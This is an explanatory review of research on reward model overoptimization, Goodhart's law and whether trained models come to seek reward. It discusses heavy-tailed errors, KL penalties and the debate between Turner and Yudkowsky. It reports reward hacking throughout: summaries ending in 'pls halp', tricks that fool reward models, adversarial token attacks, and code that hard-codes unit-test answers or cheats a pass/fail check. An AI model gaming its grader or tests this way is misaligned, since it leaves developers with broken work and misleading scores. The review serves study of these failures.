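The limit on K comes from a general inequality about how far an average can shift when a distribution moves K nats. Applied to a bell curve, it says that for any positive number t:

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Even a policy with perfect knowledge of the true values could not exceed this bound.

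The limit on M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. Since values are independent, the comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so picking one the judge didn't see gains nothing on average. The best anyone could do is pick the highest-valued of the roughly 2pM relevant answers the judge saw. The best of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and setting N to 2pM gives the second limit.

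To show that a policy can come close to this ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use all M comparisons to compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers, which reveals the set's full ranking. When a prompt arrives, the policy draws about e^K of the relevant answers from the set at random and picks the highest-ranked, which uses at most K nats. For large budgets, its gain approaches σ√(2 × min(K, log(p√(2M)))). This is lower than the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2, because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M. The result also holds when judgments are noisy, because the policy can rank answers by how often they win and the noise averages out.

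The proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected true value given the comparisons. With that proxy, any policy's average true reward equals its average proxy reward, so harder optimization never lowers the true reward, and the curve flattens and stays flat. The ideal proxy gives an average score to an answer the judge never saw, whereas a real reward model may give it a very high one. On this account, the decline in true reward comes from reward models that are overconfident about unfamiliar answers, which is easier to fix than a lack of information.

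### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward, to stand in for the true reward. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, had a language model write 600 answers to each, and split these into 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Then they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any n.

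For the smallest proxy, they fitted a straight line to the peak gold reward against each of four functions of M. R² is the share of the variation in peak gold reward that the line explains.

| Function of M | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish log M from √(log M). Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only doubles, and √(log M) plotted against log M departs from a straight line by about 4% of its total rise. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. When the labels had no noise, √(log M) fitted the two larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin.

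Developers can use the law to set the KL budget K, which should grow in step with log(pM), so each doubling of the data justifies another 0.69 nats. A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The law is more useful for deciding how much to increase a budget than for choosing one, because nobody knows p for a real dataset, and the budget is 4.6 nats lower if p is 1% rather than 100%.

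The law is much less encouraging about what the data can buy. With p set to 1 and K large enough not to matter, the theory predicts:

| Comparisons | Suggested budget (nats) | Gain relative to 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 1.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1.22 |
| 10¹⁶ | 36.8 | 2.00 |

A hundred times as much data raises the gain by only 22%, and doubling the gain would take ten quadrillion comparisons. If the gain grew with log M instead, the same hundredfold increase would raise it by 50%. The two formulas are hard to tell apart experimentally, but they lead to quite different decisions about buying data. The calmer view is right that more comparisons delay the peak, but the number needed for each further delay rises rapidly. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make overoptimization worse, cite Marklund and colleagues on the possibility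 of catastrophe, and don't present their law as reassurance.

The theory's success in the experiment is somewhat puzzling given its independence assumption, under which a comparison is useful only for the two answers in it. Every test prompt was new, so the proxies could succeed only by generalizing from answers they had seen to answers they hadn't. The theory represents this generalization very crudely, through the probability p that an old answer suits a new prompt. The fits therefore support the formula as a summary of the data more than they support the explanation behind it.

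The bell curve is another simplification. Aouad and colleagues checked the gold scores for four prompts and found that none of the four distributions followed it closely. All had a longer tail on the low side. This has little effect on the ceiling, whose proof requires only that very good answers be no more common than under a bell curve. The assumption also covers only the true values, not the proxy's errors, so it leaves open what happens when a proxy occasionally makes an enormous mistake.

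As in the 2022 study, the experiment used a reward model as the ground truth, so the proxy and gold models could share blind spots. The experiment also reports averages. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) objects that averages miss disagreements between proxy and gold rewards among the highest-scoring answers, which optimization favors most. An average over 128 prompts could be good even if a few answers were terrible, and those few matter far more for an agent that acts on its answers than for a chatbot's style.

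Finally, nobody trained a language model against these proxies. Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues imitated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to the high-scoring answers among the 8,192 they had sampled. Neither method can produce an answer that the starting model didn't write. Best-of-8,192 moves about 8 nats from the starting model, while the model that ended its summaries with "pls halp" had moved about 250.

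## The view that the worry is now about training and not about maximizing

The curves can also be read as describing a different process from the one the classical writers feared. The classical argument is about an agent that considers plans and carries out the one it expects to score highest. In reinforcement learning, developers use a score to adjust a model, and the finished model can run without the score. If OpenAI had deleted its reward model after the last training step, the overoptimized summarizer would still have written "pls halp" in its summaries.

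| | Classical agent | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is optimized | A plan | The model's weights | The choice among finished answers |
| What does the optimizing | The agent's own planning | A training algorithm | A sampling program outside the model |
| Space searched | Every plan the agent can think of | Weights reachable by many small steps | n answers from the starting model |
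| When the score matters | At every decision | Only during training | At every answer |
| An extreme result | A world covered in molecular smiley faces | A habit, such as ending every summary with a plea | One odd answer, such as "a tornado" |

Best-of-n is closer to the classical agent than reinforcement learning is because it picks the highest-scoring answer, though only from answers the starting model might have written anyway. But the gold score varied with the proxy score in much the same way under both methods, which is a reason not to separate training from maximizing too sharply.

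### Agents that try to please a grader

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, and Garrett Baker argued in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) that the extreme solutions come from designing an agent in a particular way, with an actor that proposes plans and a grader that evaluates them. Suppose developers want diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would yield, and they fully succeed in building an actor whose only aim is to find the plan with the highest grade. The actor pursues diamonds only as a way to get high grades. If some plan would trick the grader into an absurdly high estimate, the actor is searching for that plan. Such a plan is an adversarial input, meaning one built to make a system err.

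Their parable is about a mother whose son misbehaves at school. In one version, she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and Turner and Baker call him evaluation-child. In the other, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, and they call him value-child. The two boys act alike at first, but evaluation-child gradually learns how his mother judges plans. She has a crush on his gym teacher and unconsciously favors plans that involve being near the gym, so he works a little less and spends more time there. Much later, he discovers that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of her return a rating of 10 million, when good plans usually get 8 or 9. Value-child becomes just as clever but has no reason to look for the scribbles, because they involve no hard work.

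The mechanism is the optimizer's curse, which also explains the earlier auction example. One remedy is to discount surprisingly high estimates, as the formula for regressional Goodhart does. Turner and Baker answer that discounting requires correct figures for the average and the spread, and that a wide search will find the plans for which those figures are wrong. They don't think the curse is always serious. For example, someone choosing among three research projects might reject the best one because of a bad mood, but wouldn't expect the mistake to be fatal. The curse becomes extreme when something searches a vast space of plans for the one with the highest grade.

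Turner and Baker therefore blame the design, not the goal. They point out that a grader for petting dogs, planting flowers or moving a single strawberry would be as easy to exploit as a grader for human values. If so, disaster doesn't require the complexity of value, which Yudkowsky made a premise of edge instantiation. The disaster also differs in kind, because Yudkowsky's smile maximizer does produce smiles, in a form nobody wanted, whereas an actor meant to make diamonds may fool its grader and make none.

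Turner and Baker considered several repairs and rejected them. One is to improve the grader in step with the actor, since checking a plan is supposed to be easier than inventing one. They reply that checking isn't easier when the inventor knows how the checker works and builds plans to defeat it. Another is quantilizing, in which the agent chooses at random from the top few percent of some ordinary range of plans. Someone then has to define the ordinary range and determine whether most of its top plans really produce diamonds. For written answers, a language model trained on human text is a reasonable candidate for that range, and restricting a model to its best tenth of answers is effectively quantilizing, but nobody has an equally good candidate for plans that act on the world.

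The essay is about what the finished agent is trying to do. It does not condemn training with a grader, and it accepts that developers might use one to teach an actor to care about diamonds directly. It also does not object to every use of evaluation. A person who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation, but his aim is to have fun, not to find the plan he would rate highest.

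Some readers doubted that value-child could exist because they thought any planner must be maximizing something. Turner answered in a follow-up essay with an account of the boy's first day at school. When his friends start talking about the video game Fortnite, the boy predicts that this will make him daydream in math class, traces the problem to the conversation, and walks off to ask a classmate about homework. He has planned ahead and acted on his values while considering only a few options. In the same essay, Turner personally estimated the chance that developers will fail to secure a grader against an actor: about 95% if the two are equally intelligent, and about 90% if the grader is somewhat smarter. These estimates show that he expects little from better graders for an agent of this kind.

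### Reward as a training signal

If a trained model were an actor of this kind, with the reward model as its grader, the distinction would matter little in practice. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, also from 2022, argues that it generally won't be. The simplest reinforcement-learning update shows why:

change in weights = η × r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y|x)

The last factor is the direction of weight change that raises the probability of answer y fastest, and η is a small constant. The reward r only sets the size of the step. In practice, developers first subtract a typical reward from r so that below-average answers become less likely. The formula doesn't require the model to represent or want the reward. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels" habits of thought into the network.

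Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button when it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which was mostly about trash. Later the robot learns that the button changes its habits. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, since training has strengthened its trash-related habits and a robot that taught itself to press buttons would stop putting trash away.

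He had two answers to the objection that training selects for high reward and so must produce reward seekers. The first was that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't mainly try to pass on as many genes as possible. The second was that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever goes along with it. If the robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favors seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally.

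A comment on *AI Safety 101*, an introductory text, restates Goodhart's law in terms of training, saying that a flawed reward reinforces unwanted behavior and that a model that explores more widely is more likely to stumble on it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for MIRI, recounts a harmless case. OpenAI made a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained on it mentioned creatures more often, OpenAI used their outputs to train new models, and several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins excessively. The result was extreme in its way, but it can be explained without supposing that any model was searching for the highest score.

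### Whether training produces an agent that seeks the grade

The most important reply in the forum debate is that training may turn a model into evaluation-child. A system that understands the world well can follow the rule "do what I expect to be rewarded". Wherever the reward and the task differ, that rule gets more reward than "do the task", so training should favor it over time. The two rules would get equal reward only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which no real reward does.

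Under the usual training objective, training to the optimum multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), up to a constant, where r is the reward and β is the weight of the drift penalty. DPO relies on the same result. Suppose a trick that fools the reward model scores one point more than an honest answer and starts with a one-in-a-million probability. After training, the trick makes up about 2% of answers if β = 0.1 and more than 99% if β = 0.05. On this calculation, a rare trick can come to make up most answers once the drift penalty is weak enough.

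But that is the endpoint, and training may not reach it. If the model writes 100,000 answers at the original rate, there is less than a 10% chance that the trick appears even once, and an answer that never appears gets no reinforcement. Turner's argument is about how training gets to the endpoint, which critics leave out when they reason only from what scores best. What happens along the way matters less if the trick is common to begin with, since at a rate of one in a thousand it would appear about 100 times.

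Turner later conceded that in 2022 he had mostly pictured a robot that starts out knowing nothing about rewards, whereas a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen reward-directed thoughts the model already has. He now considers reward seeking more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. He would count himself wrong if someone published a case of a system that met two conditions. It would have to have learned from such training to choose reward without the task over the task without reward, more than 70% of the time and in varied settings. It would also have to have tried to influence the reward signal itself.

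That strict test excludes a model that hard-codes the answers to unit tests, because Turner counts this as finding an unintended solution rather than pursuing reward for its own sake. The distinction is psychologically sound, but it offers limited comfort, since both kinds of model produce code that doesn't work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes something in between, in which models behave roughly as if they were pursuing apparent success at the task, but a mix of motivations that did well in training drives much of their behavior.

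Other critics objected to the scope of the claim. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern's argument that many reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimize reward. Turner had by then limited his essay to methods that adjust a model directly, without planning ahead, which include PPO, the algorithm in Gao and colleagues' experiments. He accepted that a theoretical agent that searches through every plan would maximize its reward, and guessed that what matters is how much of a system's computation goes into search while it runs. By that criterion, a system that writes many candidate plans and executes the one a learned scorer rates highest has the actor-and-grader design again, even if training did not make either part a reward seeker.

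### Whether a goal learned in training is safer

One critic asked how the mother is supposed to produce value-child rather than almost-value-child, who values challenges that require hard work and so enrolls in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. In the diamond case, a trainer might mistakenly reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, or reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". A powerful agent that learned to value pretty, transparent rocks could fill the universe with clear quartz. On this account, strong selection for a slightly wrong target leads to bad outcomes, and it makes little difference whether the error is in a grader or in the agent's own values.

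Another critic thought value-child seems free of conflict only because the story leaves out the programmer. If the agent's concept of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the agent regards what the programmer considers an exploited loophole as a clever new way to make diamonds.

Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. Superintelligent versions of two diamond fanatics, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white, would both still make diamonds, while an agent that only wants high estimates of the number of diamonds would not. He also complained that his critics asked how anyone would instill the right values but not how anyone would build the perfect grader and the perfectly obedient actor, even though these are at least as hard and still lead to failure.

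Each side chose an example that suits its argument. Someone who wants diamonds of any color loses almost nothing if an agent prefers white ones, but loses everything if it prefers pictures of diamonds. Turner has identified a real difference, since an agent with slightly wrong values doesn't search for its own mistakes. But his critics are right that this doesn't limit the size of the original mistake, which depends on what values training instills and can't be determined from invented examples.

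### Three gaps between a model and what people want

The curves measure only part of this process. leogao divided the distance between an RLHF model and human wishes into three gaps:

- **Train–test gap.** The reward model, and the language model trained on it, are less reliable on inputs unlike those in training. The summaries that ended in "pls halp" are an example.
- **Data–reward-model gap.** The reward model doesn't capture its own data perfectly.
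- **Intent–data gap.** The data don't reflect what people want, as when raters approved of a robot hand that only appeared to hold an object.

The 2022 experiment had no gap between intent and data, because the gold model both supplied the labels and graded the results. Even a flat, harmless curve would therefore not have addressed that gap, which leogao thought might be most of the problem.

Each of Yudkowsky's two answers to Hibbard illustrates one of these gaps. A recognizer that has learned from correctly labeled photos but accepts molecular smiley faces has a train–test gap, the kind of error that the gold-model curves measure. If a perfect recognizer leads a machine to wire people's faces into smiles, the problem is an intent–data gap, which the curves don't measure.

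The similar peaks for the two sizes of language model are also some evidence that the models weren't searching for high scores themselves, since a larger model should have been better at such a search. leogao called this evidence very preliminary and thought further study might be relevant to theories of optimization inside a model. The result fits Turner's account, but the models were small and their task was to answer a prompt, so they had little occasion to plan.

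### How the classical authors now state the problem

Yudkowsky has objected to the familiar reading of his best-known example, in which people tell an AI to make paperclips and it turns the world into paperclips. In an October 2022 Twitter exchange recorded in *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, he called this reading "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and the related lesson "false and not valuable". According to the wiki article *Paperclip maximizer*, he meant that people try to give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that seems completely arbitrary to them. The article replaces paperclips with tiny molecular squiggles, which nobody would ask for.

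Forum writers often call these two failures outer and inner misalignment. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* calls outer misalignment the "literal genie" problem, in which the system is rewarded for the wrong thing. Inner misalignment is goal misgeneralization, in which the system learns a goal that matches the reward in training but differs from it elsewhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares put the inner failure at the center of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* list the questions it covers, such as why an AI trained to be helpful would end up wanting the wrong things, and how gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights) differs from natural selection. The thesis quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current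 techniques" would kill everyone, is also about method. The host's summary of Soares's podcast appearance for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) referred to "alien drives" in systems that are "grown" rather than "crafted".

A commenter on the *IABIED Book Review* argued that we should expect the inner failure because training data are full of tiny systematic effects that engineers don't know about, so the goal that best fits the data usually isn't the one they had in mind. In a medical example from Rogero's report, networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans learned to identify scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

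Yudkowsky and Soares still treat badly stated goals as a problem, but now as one of several and not the main one. Rogero begins with the familiar point that developers train on imperfect proxies, and adds that when cheating succeeds, training reinforces it. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't demand a perfect statement of human values. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he wasn't talking about exact human values, and that even getting a powerful AI not to kill everyone was too much to ask of existing techniques.

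People disagree about whether Yudkowsky has changed his mind. One forum reader wondered why he had let almost everyone misread the paperclip story for a decade before complaining. His 2016 page on edge instantiation is plainly about designers who write down a scoring function that leaves things out. But his older reply to Hibbard about photos of smiles already concerned what a system learns from examples, so he didn't retreat to the worry about training because of the overoptimization curves. His emphasis has shifted, and developers' switch from hand-written goals to learned ones is a good enough reason for that.

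In the restated worry, the AI is still a maximizer. It learns a strange goal and pursues it to the limit, producing molecular squiggles. This is edge instantiation with the error in the learned goal instead of the stated one. Turner also rejects the step from learning a goal to pursuing it to the limit, because he doubts that a trained agent must search for the extreme of anything. The overoptimization curves are evidence about how a training signal goes wrong. To test whether a trained system pursues its goal to the limit, researchers would have to vary how much planning it does, but the 2022 experiments varied only its size and how far training had moved it.

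## What happens to true quality when optimization is pushed without limit

The three views first disagree about what happens beyond the measured part of the curve. If optimization never stops, true quality could keep rising more slowly than the proxy, return to its starting level, or fall far below it. Only the last is the disaster Yudkowsky described, and a measured rise and fall doesn't show whether quality will end up far below its starting level or just return to it.

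The names used in the literature can obscure whether quality falls below its starting level or only returns to it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use their title phrase for a return to the starting level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law "strong" when further optimization does harm, but in their main example quality also ends where it began. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the forum post behind the first paper, objected that returning to the start isn't very bad, and that a company like OpenAI might take the result as permission to go ahead. The authors replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network completely loses an old skill while learning a new one. They added that for a superintelligent system the starting point might itself be a disaster,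 because a random choice among everything it could do might wreck the world.

True quality can fall below its starting level, as it did in at least one experiment, where reinforcement learning on legal questions lowered a model's accuracy by 43 percentage points. How far quality can fall, and why, depends on the kind of error in the proxy.

### Why ordinary noise never turns the curve down

The mildest case is normally distributed noise that is independent of quality. By the noise formula from Gao and colleagues, when noise and quality have equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in quality. If each has a standard deviation of one, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers scores about 4.6 points above average, of which 2.3 are quality and 2.3 are noise. The highest-scoring of a million scores about 6.9 above average, of which 3.4 are quality. If the noise has nine times the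 variance of quality, only a tenth of each gain is quality, but the highest-scoring of a million answers is still better than the highest-scoring of 1,000.

The formula is a straight line with a positive slope, so noise of this kind can't explain the fall in the gold reward. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise violated the formula's assumptions or something other than noise contributed to the fall.

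One of those assumptions is that the noise has nothing to do with quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped it while keeping the bell curves. With scores measured from their average, their result amounts to:

expected quality = score × (Var(true) + Cov) / (Var(true) + Var(noise) + 2 Cov)

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive if better answers tend to get larger errors and negative if worse answers do. The line is still straight. If quality has variance 1, error has variance 4, and the covariance is −1.5, the slope is −0.5/2, so each extra point of score lowers quality by a quarter of a point. But optimizing that proxy does harm from the first step, and a developer would probably notice. When quality varies more than the error does, the slope is always positive. Quality can't rise and then fall in either case, so bell curves can't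 explain the measured curves.

### What the two coefficients measure

Gao and colleagues interpret a and b, the gain and loss terms in their fitted formulas, as signs of two kinds of failure. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. If well-behaved noise were the only problem, the gold reward would also rise in proportion to d, but with a smaller slope. They therefore attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and a to regressional Goodhart. If the proxy's slope were 1 and a were 0.6 (invented values), noise would account for the difference of 0.4.

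"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes b, the coefficient for the eventual decline in true reward, mostly to extremal Goodhart. On this account, b shrank as reward models grew because larger models hold up better on unfamiliar answers. Collecting fresh comparisons during a run would reduce the loss from b but would not reduce the noise in a, the coefficient for the initial gain.

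In the forum discussion of the paper by Gao and colleagues, a reader doubted that the effects separate so cleanly. leogao thought that at least some regressional Goodhart does separate, namely the part caused by noise that satisfies the formula's assumptions. But other kinds of noise can bend the curve down by themselves. A fit would include that loss in b even if none of the inputs were unfamiliar to the reward model, so the coefficient measures how strongly the curve bends but can't identify the cause.

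Gao and colleagues' data stop far short of the endless fall in gold score that both formulas imply, which they call an "unbounded loss of utility". Their longest best-of-n run reached only about 10 nats. Best-of-n also can't follow its formula forever, because as n grows, it settles on the single answer to each prompt that the proxy scores highest, and that answer has a finite gold score. The fitted curve doesn't show whether that answer is a minor failure or something far worse.

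### How heavy-tailed error defeats a KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues split the proxy into true quality plus an error, and asked when a KL penalty guarantees a good result. The answer depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. In a bell curve, which has a light tail, fewer than 1% of the values more than four standard deviations above average are more than five above. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially. For example, if the chance of exceeding t is t⁻³, about half of the values above 100 are also above 125.

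Kwa and colleagues proved that relaxing the penalty for moving away from the starting model lets quality grow without limit if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an enormous average reward even though they barely differ from the starting model and are no better than it.

Suppose a model behaves exactly as before, except that one answer in 100,000 now earns a reward of about 1,000,000. This adds 10 to its average reward. Let p be how often the new model gives such answers and q how often the starting model did. When p is small but much larger than q, the cost is:

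KL ≈ p × log(p/q)

If the chance of a reward above t is t⁻³, then q, the chance of a reward above 1,000,000, is 10⁻¹⁸. The logarithm of 10⁻⁵/10⁻¹⁸ is about 30, so the KL divergence is about 10⁻⁵ × 30 = 0.0003 nats, roughly a six-hundredth of the KL divergence of best-of-2. If the chance is e⁻ᵗ instead, log(1/q) is 1,000,000 and the KL divergence is about 10 nats.

A reward of a billion, given once in 100 million answers, also adds 10 to the average. This requires a KL divergence of 0.0000004 nats with the heavy tail and still requires 10 nats with the exponential tail. Even the most efficient way of adding 10 to the average of an exponentially distributed reward requires 7.6 nats. A KL penalty therefore discourages raising the average reward when tails are light but has almost no effect when they are heavy. In the heavy-tailed case, at least 99,999 answers in 100,000 are the same as before,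 so the typical user sees no improvement.

Kwa and colleagues proved a similar result for simple selection, where a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of the kept answers returns to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. In the table's example, quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one column, the error added to quality is at least 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability x⁻³. In the other, the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

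| Answers kept | KL (nats) | Quality, heavy-tailed noise | Quality, bell-curve noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 in 10 | 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| About 1 in 10 | 2.4 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| 1 in 36 | 3.6 | 1.11 | 1.62 |
| 1 in 940 | 6.8 | 0.31 | 2.37 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 0.03 | 3.50 |

A developer who keeps the highest-scoring tenth of answers would find almost no difference between the two kinds of noise. At the extreme, a very high score most likely comes from a good answer with some luck if the noise follows a bell curve, but from an ordinary answer with an enormous error if the noise is heavy-tailed. The heavy-tailed column rises, peaks and falls much like the measured curves, even though the error is pure noise throughout. The column never drops below zero.

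El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when true quality has a heavier tail than the proxy's error, the proxy becomes an excellent guide among the top scorers. This could happen if a few answers are worth vastly more than the rest, as with research ideas.

These results show which outcomes a KL penalty permits, but training may not reach them. In the worked example, the starting model would give a million-point answer once in 10¹⁸ tries, so reinforcement learning would almost certainly never produce one. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds and that quality might grow along with the reward. They are more pessimistic about cases where developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. A model trained this way can raise its reward by improving its answers, hacking more often, or hacking more severely. Once its reward is large, it gains more by sacrificing quality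 to make the hacks more severe than by making them less frequent, so Kwa and colleagues expect quality to end near its starting level.

### Whether real rewards have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with the models and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 2. The distribution of rewards looked close to a bell curve, except for Starling on random text, where the result was ambiguous.

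Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also ran an adversarial search, swapping tokens to maximize Starling's score. The best sequence they found scored only about 2.2, and its probability under Llama was around e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A model that gave this answer 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03 points. With the same divergence, a developer could instead keep only the best of about 600,000 answers.

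This is decent evidence that the easy hack isn't available against these models, but it is far from conclusive. A sample of 16,000 provides little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured the whole reward, not the error alone. A light-tailed reward normally implies a light-tailed error, but the error could still be heavy-tailed if quality happens to offset the large errors.

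Later work found similar results in ordinary use and worse ones under attack. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the tail heavier by raising each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. The eighth power turns a reward of 2 into 256 and a reward of 0.5 into about 0.004. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the altered rewards and graded it with a stronger "gold" reward model. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward kept climbing.

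With a penalty based on Rényi divergence instead, the gold reward generally rose and leveled off. Rényi divergence penalizes making a rare answer common much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the worked case with the t⁻³ tail, the order-2 version is log(p²/q), or about 18 nats, compared with 0.0003 for KL divergence. The drawback is that it also heavily penalizes rare answers that are good. In a comment on the forum post, a co-author made this point about a closely related penalty and thought it would probably help only when the starting model is already capable.

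In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it raw token numbers. Such attacks can earn high rewards for nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards grew heavier than a bell curve's, and a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. The setup was artificial because the reward model never saw the prompt. Also, a tail heavier than a bell curve's isn't necessarily heavy in Kwa's sense, and his theorem covers the starting model's rewards, not those of a model trained to attack. Still, an optimizer that learns to search for errors can find larger ones than random sampling does.

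*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy tail" in a different sense. It scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and calls a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum. By this measure, tails varied greatly between prompts. The experiments are more useful here for how they measured true quality, since they checked answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions against the correct ones. With n up to 1,024, accuracy under best-of-n typically rose and then fell, as human and GPT-4 ratings had in earlier experiments.

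The usual advice to cap or squash rewards does not always help. Squashing every score into a fixed range doesn't change the ranking of answers, which is all that best-of-n uses, so best-of-n picks the same bad answer as before. Squashing does remove the easy hack in reinforcement learning, which responds to the size of a reward.

Some rewards are naturally heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks for profit, since financial returns have heavy tails. Capping the reward would make it safer to optimize, but the agent would then have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

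By contrast, a pass-or-fail check, such as a set of unit tests, cannot give a rare enormous reward, because no answer can earn more than a pass. The outcome therefore depends on how common cheating is compared with honest success. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks honestly and cheats its way through another 1%. If optimization keeps only passing answers, in their original proportions, about 95% of the results are correct. On harder tasks, where the model succeeds honestly once in 10,000 tries and still cheats 1% of the time, 99% of the results are cheats, although the share of correct answers has risen a hundredfold, from 0.01% to about 1%. Whether the developer is better or worse off depends on how much harm a cheat does compared with an honest failure.

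### Errors that depend on quality

Light tails alone don't explain why quality fell in the OpenAI experiments. If the error were light-tailed and independent of quality, quality should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error isn't independent, since whatever makes a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer bad. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's own models might have heavier tails than the open ones.

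Several readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* had already rejected the assumption that a proxy's error is independent of true quality. One pointed to the smile example, where the proxy stops tracking happiness once imitation faces far outnumber people. The same reader imagined an expert judging research proposals, one of which contains superhuman psychological manipulation. Such errors do not resemble random noise added to an otherwise sound judgment.

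Small departures from independence can be enough to stop quality rising. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the error follows one with a standard deviation of 2. If they are independent, quality rises without limit. Now remove the error entirely for every answer whose quality is above 1 or below −1. The proxy is more accurate than before, but only mediocre answers can now get lucky, so they fill the top of the ranking and quality never gets past about 1. (Kwa and colleagues, who devised the example, give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the least luck.)

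True quality can end below its starting level only if the error depends on it in some way. The forum post acknowledges that independent error can't produce that result, and it considers extremal Goodhart more important overall, though it doesn't model it. Tests of reward tails therefore help to decide between steady improvement and wasted effort, but they can't rule out a fall below the starting level. Whether that happens depends on what the most overrated answers are like. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, for instance, the proxy measures its own attributes perfectly and the damage comes from competition for resources, so no large random error is needed.

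Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which quality falls from an average of 1 to its minimum of 0. In this case, worse answers tend to get larger errors. When the score reaches 100 times the smallest possible error, expected quality is about one ten-thousandth if the chance of a large error x shrinks as x⁻², and one millionth if it shrinks as x⁻³. The lighter tail is worse here because only the very worst answers can still produce an error that large. Light tails are therefore not always safe when error and quality are linked.

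In that example the loss stops at zero, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that it can continue without limit. In their construction, quality is at best 0, and very bad answers are exponentially rare. The proxy's error has the same variance and averages zero at every level of quality, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse answers. The chance of an error above x shrinks as x⁻⁴ at quality 0 and as x⁻³·¹ at quality −9. Each tenfold increase in the required score therefore makes the bad answer about eight times as likely relative to the good one. The bad answer eventually dominates, however rare it was at first, until still worse answers overtake it. Expected quality therefore falls without limit. A developer who checked the mean and variance of the proxy's error at every level of quality would find nothing wrong.

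## Whether developers can find the peak and stop there

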